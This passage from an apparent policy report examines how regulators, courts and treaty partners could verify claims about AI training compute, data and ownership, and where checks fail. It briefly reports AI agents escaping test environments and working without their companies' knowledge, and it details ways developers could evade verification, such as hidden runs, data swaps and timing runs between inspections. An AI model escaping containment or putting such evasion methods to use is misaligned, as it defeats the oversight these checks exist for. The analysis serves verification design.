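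| Compute accounting | The claimant's chips had enough time for the training. Open: what they did with it. Assumes meters covered that period. | The chips were busy for long enough. Open: what they computed. Assumes the developer didn't declare the same hours twice. | The known chips had no room for a large undeclared run. Open: unknown chips. Assumes the declared work is real and the utilization figure is right. | Nothing. Open: the content of the data. No assumption about the meters helps. | The developer didn't secretly train a large teacher on these chips. Open: teachers trained elsewhere. Assumes the declared work is real. |

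Some evidence does carry over from one goal to another. In an ownership dispute, for example, compute accounting can rule out a claimant. The training in the running example took about 3.5 million chip-hours, so a company with only 500 such chips would have needed almost ten months. If the company's meters show that it never had that much chip time, it didn't train the model.

### A perfect proof and a second run

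Suppose the developer in the running example produces a flawless zero-knowledge proof for all 15 trillion tokens, but has also secretly trained a second 70-billion-parameter model on 30 trillion tokens in another data center. The proof doesn't reveal the second run, because it is calculated only from the first run's data, settings and weights. The verifier confirms 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, just as it would for an honest developer who had trained nothing else. The dishonest developer has used three times as much in total, and its second model alone is above the EU threshold.

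Better cryptography wouldn't help, because it would make the verifier more certain about the declared run, and the declaration doesn't include the second run. A regulator could require a proof for every model that a company releases, which would cover the second model if the company sold it. But the company could use the second model internally, or have it write training data for the first one.

### A balanced account and the wrong data

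The compute estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens doesn't depend on the content of the text. If one developer trains on 15 trillion licensed tokens and another replaces 1.5 trillion of them with pirated books, both need 3.5 million chip-hours, and in both cases the declared training accounts for all of that time. Adding prohibited text to the declared data would take at least a few extra chip-hours, but replacing licensed text with it takes none, so a regulator couldn't detect the swap even by measuring chip-hours perfectly.

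Knowing what kind of work the chips did isn't enough either. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against attempts to disguise the work. Even if it were always right, the regulator would learn only that the chips were training a model, not which text they were training it on.

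Baker and colleagues acknowledge a related limit on their whole system, which also checks the declarations themselves. They expect it could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little compute.

### One record and nobody to compare it with

Chang and colleagues count a forgery as successful if the verifier approves it instead of the honest record. This definition assumes that the verifier also has the honest record. When a regulator has only one record, that record is chosen however low its accuracy is.

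The regulator could create competition by forging a few records for the same weights. If the developer's record scored lower than the forgeries, the regulator would have a reason to investigate. If it scored higher, the regulator would know only that the record was better than its own forgeries.

The method also assumes that a forger wants to spend less than honest training would cost, which may not be true of a developer hiding prohibited data. Chang and colleagues point out that a forger with an unlimited budget could in principle search through all possible records until it found the honest one.

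Even if the regulator could be sure that the record was genuine, the score would not show whether the developer had licensed its training images. The score depends on how well new networks, trained on the reconstructed images, classify the verifier's test images. The verifier takes those from a public dataset or chooses images that the disputed model classifies confidently. A developer who trained on unlicensed photographs would score as well as one who had paid for photographs of the same kind.

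### A true record of a distilled model

The 33-billion-parameter student described earlier has a completely accurate transcript, which records random starting weights and 10 trillion tokens of text. If human authors had written exactly the same text, the fingerprints, the order of the data and the checkpoints could all be identical, so repeating the training can't show whether a teacher model was involved.

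Unlike the developer with a second run, this developer has given the verifier the relevant evidence. The teacher's text is in the dataset, and the verifier may be able to recognize it, for instance by a watermark. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that a declaration is accurate from checking that what it declares follows the rules. A developer can declare prohibited data openly and hope nobody notices. Re-execution checks only accuracy, so the verifier needs another test to find the teacher's text.

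The law could require the record to name each document's source, as Akgül and colleagues' manifest does for fine-tuning data. But the Data Provenance Initiative, which they cite, found licensing and attribution problems across widely used datasets, so even an honest developer may not know who or what wrote some of its text.

### Does proof-of-training-data also solve proof-of-learning?

Choi and colleagues claim that any valid proof-of-training-data protocol can also serve as proof-of-learning, because the compute used can be calculated from the size of the dataset. Nobody has a protocol that fully meets their definition. If they are right, one that did would have to be able to show a customer that a contractor did the training, and show a court who trained a disputed model.

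The claim is right in the customer's case. If the contractor trained on 10 trillion tokens but declares 15 trillion, the declared dataset is false and the verifier will reject it. The contractor can't save money with a cheap forgery, since the protocol stops even forgeries that cost more than training.

The customer has to count every use of the data, because going through 3.75 trillion tokens four times takes as much compute as going through 15 trillion once. If the protocol treats the number of passes as a setting, a contractor could make two passes and declare four. The contractor would have told the truth about the dataset and lied only about a setting, which the definition doesn't require the verifier to catch. Listing each use of a text as a separate data point solves this problem.

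An imperfect protocol may also be good enough for the customer. In the running example, the existing protocol could miss 100 million extra tokens. That matters a great deal if the tokens come from pirated books, but they change the compute by less than a thousandth of a percent.

The claim fails for the court. In the formal definition, the verifier decides from the data, the settings, the checkpoints, the final weights and its own random choices. None of these identifies who submitted the record, so whether the definition requires the verifier to reject a thief depends on how much of the record the thief stole.

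| What the thief has besides the weights | What the definition requires of the verifier |
|---|---|
| Only unrelated data | Reject the record, because the dataset is false |
| The training data, but not their order | Reject the record, because the definition treats the dataset as an ordered list |
| The training data in the right order, but no checkpoints | Nothing, because the dataset is true and the checkpoints are false |
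| The complete transcript | Accept the record, because it is true |

The last row is the most serious. A valid protocol has to accept a stolen transcript from the thief, because otherwise it would also reject the same transcript from the owner. The order of the data gives the owner little protection. In Choi and colleagues' scheme, it depends only on the data and a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, few by the standards of cryptography. The definition also allows both error rates to be as high as one half, so a technically valid protocol could reject an honest owner half the time.

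Being able to repeat a training run exactly helps a verifier find hidden data but makes ownership harder to prove. A stranger willing to pay for the compute could recreate Gensyn's published OPEN-1B run bit for bit and pass every test of its history. Proof-of-learning doesn't count this as a failure, because the stranger would have spent as much as the original trainer.

The owner can fill most of the gap by making a signed and dated commitment during training. A valid proof-of-training-data protocol would then serve the court as well as the customer, unless an insider copied the files as they were being created.

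### Combining protocols

The combined protocol of Choi and colleagues already pairs tests that cover each other's gaps. For example, if a developer leaves out text to disguise an addition, the test for skipped data catches it. A developer who adds data to every segment makes the weights move further throughout the run, so no segment stands out. The verifier therefore also repeats a few random segments to learn how far the weights should normally move. Choi and colleagues warn that new combinations of attacks might still defeat tests that stop each attack separately.

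The most useful pair of methods for verifying a compute limit is re-execution, which checks that the declared work took place, and compute accounting, which limits the time left for undeclared work. Together, they still cannot detect hidden chips or small amounts of prohibited data.

Re-execution requires access to the developer's data, which many developers would refuse to give. Choi and colleagues suggest the developer might hand over only fingerprints of the data and supply the data on a secure cluster. Baker and colleagues describe how this could work between parties who distrust each other. The verifier provides and runs the chips, while the developer controls what information leaves the building.

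Gaps that are harmless separately can add up. The developer in the running example needs 3.7 × 10^24 hidden FLOP to reach the EU threshold. If the accounts and the search for unknown chips could each miss 3 × 10^24, each check would look adequate, but the developer could hide 6 × 10^24 by splitting its training between the two. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit, which would be 1.85 × 10^24 here.

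For prohibited data, a verifier could combine a proof of training with questions about the data. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) lists outside authentication, trusted sources and additional proofs as ways to ensure a dataset is authentic. In ZKAudit, according to Allen and colleagues, the developer first proves that the committed data led to the committed weights, and auditors can later request the result of a calculation on either. An auditor could ask how many documents match a list of pirated books, although a paraphrased book could avoid a match. The training proof and the answer concern the same commitment, so the developer can't train on one dataset and submit another for comparison. The main weakness of Sharma's protocol was that it allowed this swap.

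Liu and Sharma fingerprint the weights before and after every update and replay a random sample of updates. The fingerprint after one update has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a trainer can't easily insert extra training between them. By replaying only 1% of updates, they detected almost every substitution large enough to poison a model. They also reliably detected added data, which the memorization test misses. But their experiments spread the altered data evenly over the run. If the running example took a million updates, 100 million prohibited tokens could be packed into about seven batches, and replaying 1% of updates would have only about a 7% chance of catching any of them.

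In an ownership dispute, a court could use trajectory matching to rank the rival records without seeing any training data, then use re-execution to repeat a few steps of the top-ranked record and check that they are possible. This would expose only a small part of the owner's data. However, both methods are most reliable when faking a record costs at least as much as training, and *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking scientists' training runs, repeats the warning that forgers have already fooled re-execution with cheaper fakes.

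Such shared weaknesses matter when a verifier combines tests. Two tests that each miss 30% of forgeries would together miss 9% if they fail independently, but 30% if they fail against the same forgeries. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend several complete layers of verification that rely on different things, such as chips, separate sensors and staff.

Even a verifier who used all five protocols could miss undeclared work done outside the records and the known chips. The transcript, proofs and meter readings could all be true while the developer trained another model on uncounted chips. They could also be true if another company's model wrote much of the training text, unless the text contained something the verifier could recognize.

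Employees might know about a hidden data center or about text bought from another company's model, and Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programs and interviews can help with every part of verification. How much these methods help depends on how many employees know and how loyal they are to the developer. A handful of people could arrange to buy the text, far fewer than it takes to build and run a hidden data center.

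## Choosing what to verify for a given law or agreement

No verifier needs to catch all five lies. How sure a verifier has to be depends on the penalties it can impose and what it loses if it is wrong.

### What each verifier needs

| Verifier | Lies that would defeat the purpose | Lies that matter little | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court in an ownership dispute | Claiming someone else's model; presenting a derived copy as original | Hiding compute spent on other models | Often just "more likely than not" |
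| Buyer of outsourced training | Claiming work never done; delivering a stolen or derived model | Hiding compute spent on other customers | Enough to make honesty the better choice |
| Domestic regulator | Hiding compute or an earlier model, under a threshold law; hiding data, under copyright or privacy law | Claiming someone else's model | Enough to deter, given the fines |
| Party to an international agreement | Hiding compute, including with invented work as cover | Claiming someone else's model; hiding unlicensed books | Very high, and before the training ends |

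In an American or English civil case between two companies that both claim to have trained a model, a fairly weak test can be enough if they get different results. Suppose the real trainer passes re-execution 95% of the time and a thief with a forged record passes 30% of the time. If one company passes, the other fails and the court has no other evidence, the odds that the first company is the trainer are (0.95 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.3), or about 44 to 1. If both pass, the odds stay even. The hard part is finding out whether a thief would really pass 30% of the time.

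A buyer who holds a deposit can manage with a few random checks, as calculated earlier. But a contractor who delivers a stolen model may do more harm than one who stops training early, because the buyer could lose the right to use the model it paid for. Also checking the starting weights takes little compute.

The chance of detection a domestic regulator needs depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a developer saves €20 million by hiding compute to avoid the EU's systemic-risk duties, keeps the savings if caught, and faces the maximum fine, which is the higher of 3% of turnover and €15 million. With a turnover of €50 billion, it risks a fine of €1.5 billion, so a 2% chance of detection would deter it. With a turnover of €2 billion, it risks €60 million, and the chance must be above a third. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million risks only €15 million, so the fine wouldn't deter it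 even if it were certain to be caught. But *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) notes that the European Commission can also restrict access to a model, which could cost a start-up far more than the fine.

Some laws need less certainty. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) says comprehensive monitoring of training may not directly apply to laws that rely mainly on legal liability or on companies reporting the results of their own safety frameworks.

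Treaty partners need the most verification, because late detection may be useless. Barnett points out that a government can't easily prove it has deleted every copy of a model, and that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs can run on a few. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and a prohibited training run takes 60. A run that begins at a random time has a one-in-three chance of finishing before the next visit. A government that knows the schedule can make sure it finishes in time by starting the day after a visit. Inspectors may still find evidence of the run, but only after the model has been trained.

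### What to verify first

The case for starting with compute is mostly practical. Shavit argues that the largest training runs need so many specialized chips that only sizable organizations can do them, and inspectors can visit those organizations. He compares AI chips, which can train a beneficial model or a harmful one, to uranium centrifuges, which can produce reactor fuel or weapons material. Since 1970, states have relied on inspections to tell which material a country is making. Chip production is also highly concentrated, and Barnett thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than those already sold.

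The main objection to a fixed compute threshold is that it loses its meaning as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. At the slowest of these rates, the declared 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP would produce as much ability as 10^25 FLOP did five months earlier. At the fastest, it would match what 10^25 FLOP produced about six weeks earlier. Barnett proposes lowering the threshold when necessary and restricting research that makes training more efficient. Restricting research would be a large sacrifice, and research is harder to inspect than chips. Scher and Thiergart call the compute limit a proxy, used because the field doesn't yet understand safety well enough to discuss a better rule.

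Others would start with evidence about individual workloads. A verifier can't tell from a total in FLOP whether the chips were used to translate novels or design pathogens, so the total is of little use for checking compliance with a rule on what AI may do. Baker and colleagues argue that much of the verification problem is the same for any rule, because the verifier has to identify the models, data and code that the chips used, and can then run the tests the rule requires.

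In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive set out principles for American AI legislation on November 30 (Amodei, 2026). He suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A developer could break that rule without training anything, by having the model write research code, so a regulator would have to know what the model was working on.

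Workload evidence can also reveal hidden compute. In the accounting example, the hidden training took 2.1 million of the 8 million active chip-hours, or about 26%. If the verifier checked 11 active chip-hours chosen at random and could always recognize undeclared work, it would have a better than 95% chance of finding some. With workload evidence, the verifier would also no longer need a separate estimate of utilization to calculate total compute.

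However, this evidence is intrusive and hard to collect. Somebody has to record what enters and leaves the machines, keep the records secret and decide what a workload was for. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around monitoring on or next to the chips until researchers make substantial progress. Like compute accounting, workload evidence misses chips the regulator doesn't know about. If a law sets only a compute threshold, the regulator may have no reason to learn more than the total compute used.

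The remaining position is that regulators should verify data and lineage first, since a model can gain a dangerous ability from a small amount of specialized text or from a stronger teacher model. Fine-tuning the model in the running example on 10 billion tokens of exploit code would take 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.07% of the declared training compute. Shavit acknowledges that small or fine-tuned models can cause substantial harm and leaves them outside his system.

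Small additions to the data are hard to detect, though, so a ban on them might mostly constrain honest developers. A regulator worried about exploits could instead test whether the finished model can write them, however it learned to. The regulator would then need to verify that the developer didn't submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking in protected hardware that the two models have the same weights and code. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage.

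The positions overlap more than they seem to, because Shavit's inspectors would also use training transcripts to check rules on data and methods, after finding out which runs took place. Regulators should verify compute first when one undeclared run would defeat the rule's purpose, since testing declared models won't reveal that run. They should start elsewhere in a copyright or distillation dispute, because an accurate compute total doesn't show whether the developer trained on the disputed data.

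### What authorities can demand today

Enforcement currently relies on declarations. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models in the EU, has the most developed powers. It sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they complied with copyright law.

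The EU's AI Office can demand any information necessary to show compliance, and a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the AI Act. Mätzler adds that the Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The weakness of this approach showed within three months. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on November 6, after AI agents escaped from their test environments. Companies must report such incidents, but Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture. She mentioned investigations as a possible next step.

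Three civil-society groups, joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers, complained in November that the most demanding EU duties depend on what companies say about themselves. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

In the United States, six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The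 accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls and monitoring work, which it could do without finding out how many tokens a model trained on.

The same question applies to audit requirements in state laws, such as Illinois's SB 315. An audit tests a developer's claims about training only if the auditor examines the training records or the chips, so a developer could pass an audit of its safety procedures while telling any of the five lies.

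Governments and companies have made further promises since September, but these don't fill the gap. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they promised shutdown mechanisms and that the French group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. Neither tests nor shutdown mechanisms would show how a developer trained its model.

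American law may change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, although the White House may resist, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei's proposals include independent evaluators who work inside companies with access much like an employee's. The European Commission's AI Office is considering a similar idea, and the Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Evaluators inside a company might notice undocumented training. But their presence wouldn't be a technical proof, and neither the EU requests nor the American accord calls for one.

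### Secrets, false alarms and doubtful mismatches

Re-execution can expose more than its small samples suggest. Repeating 59 of the running example's 1,000 segments would show the verifier 885 billion tokens, or 5.9% of the data. The verifier also needs the weights at both ends of each segment. Checking fewer segments would expose less of the data, but checking even one from late in training would still give the verifier a checkpoint nearly as valuable as the finished model.

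A court can give access only to a neutral expert. Rival states need stronger protection, since either might use an inspection to steal a model. On a secure cluster like the one described earlier, isolated machines could run the tests and report only a short result in an agreed format. Each side could check a copy of everything the other side's equipment sent out, so they would have less need to trust each other's chips. The engineering for this is far from finished.

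Some checks require developers to reveal less. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between groups of chips, which inspectors could check with access to the cables but not the code. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to one another and a very slow one to everything else. They could still run a model that answers users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but they couldn't be used efficiently in a large training run, which requires sharing gradients between groups.

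Verification can also do harm when it works as designed. Baker and colleagues warn that it could slow innovation and concentrate information and power. They suggest restricting it to very large uses of compute and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

Verification can also lead to false accusations, which can outnumber correct ones, as with membership inference. Suppose a regulator checks 100 training runs a year, of which two are dishonest. Its test catches 90% of dishonest runs and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it will flag 1.8 dishonest runs and 4.9 honest ones, so only 27% of flagged runs will be dishonest. If the regulator applies a second test with the same error rates to the flagged runs, and the two tests fail independently, 87% of the runs flagged by both will be dishonest. Repeating the first test on the same hardware might not help,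 because rounding could cause the same mismatch in an honest run again.

Even a real mismatch could come from a faulty chip or an error in the verifier's software rather than from hidden training. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, a verifier who makes 3,000 checks a year should expect about three false alarms. Ten or more would occur by chance in only about one year in 900, so the parties could agree in advance that ten failures in a year trigger an inspection. Someone still has to look into each failure, because a cheat could otherwise hide several violations among the false alarms.

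The investigation should become more intrusive only as the verifier rules out innocent explanations. The verifier can first repeat the calculation, then run it on the original type of GPU, then ask for more of the record, and then visit the site. The rules should also say what happens if the developer refuses. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, verifiers could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, and that an agreement on AI could make refusal itself a violation.

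Virkkunen said that companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing. Undeclared work on a company's chips might therefore be something its agents started without its knowledge, rather than a lie or a malfunction. A law with a compute threshold may count the work anyway, but the company's intent would affect the penalty and whether a treaty partner treated the episode as cheating.

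### A checklist and a worked case

1. Write down the exact fact that the rule depends on, and whether the developer would want to overstate or understate it.
2. Decide whether the claim concerns one model or everything the developer ran.
3. Get dated fingerprints of the records before revealing what the checks will cover.
4. Choose a test that an honest developer would pass and this particular liar would fail.
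5. Set the amount of checking by comparing the gain from the lie with the penalty.
6. Agree on who sees the secrets and what happens after a mismatch.
7. State the finding together with the assumptions it depends on.

Suppose a developer says it trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and the AI Office doubts this. The office has to decide whether the total compute that counts under EU law exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a total the developer has a motive to understate. It doesn't need to establish who first designed the model, and whether the developer trained on pirated books would be a separate inquiry.

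The Office should first correct the estimate. If the usual formula is as far off as it was for OPEN-1B, the declared run took about 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold. The developer could then cross the threshold by training on about 5.6 trillion hidden tokens, instead of 8.8 trillion.

The Office's first letter should ask for the chip-hours used at each site, the origin of the starting weights, any training text that other models generated, and fingerprints of the transcript. The letter shouldn't yet name the segments the Office plans to repeat. The developer might dispute whether the Office's power to demand information covers checkpoints, and the Office should settle that before it needs them.

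Once the records are fixed, the Office can count the parameters, check that the starting weights are random, and look for segments where the weights moved unusually far. It can also repeat 20 randomly chosen segments. That takes about 1.26 × 10^23 FLOP by the usual formula, or 70,000 chip-hours on the chips in the earlier example. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $140,000, far less than the fines at stake.

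None of this would reveal a separate run that fed into the model, such as one that produced its training text. To find one, the Office has to compare the declared work with cloud bills, electricity records and chip purchases. The missing 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 1.5 million chip-hours at 50% utilization. If the unexplained chip time is well below that, the known chips probably didn't have enough time to do the missing computation. But if nobody metered the chips during training, the hours come from the developer's own logs, so this part of the finding still relies on what the developer declares. Interviews with engineers could help check it.

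The Office could also evaluate the model itself for high-impact capabilities. Finding them would matter even if the compute total stayed in doubt, because the AI Act uses compute only to presume that a model has them.

If every check found no problems, the Office could reasonably conclude that the declared run took place roughly as described and that the chips it knew about had no spare capacity for the missing compute. It would still know nothing about chips that the developer never listed. A regulator could close the case despite this gap if it can reopen it and impose a fine later, but the gap would be unacceptable to a treaty partner that needed to be sure no run above 10^25 FLOP had taken place.
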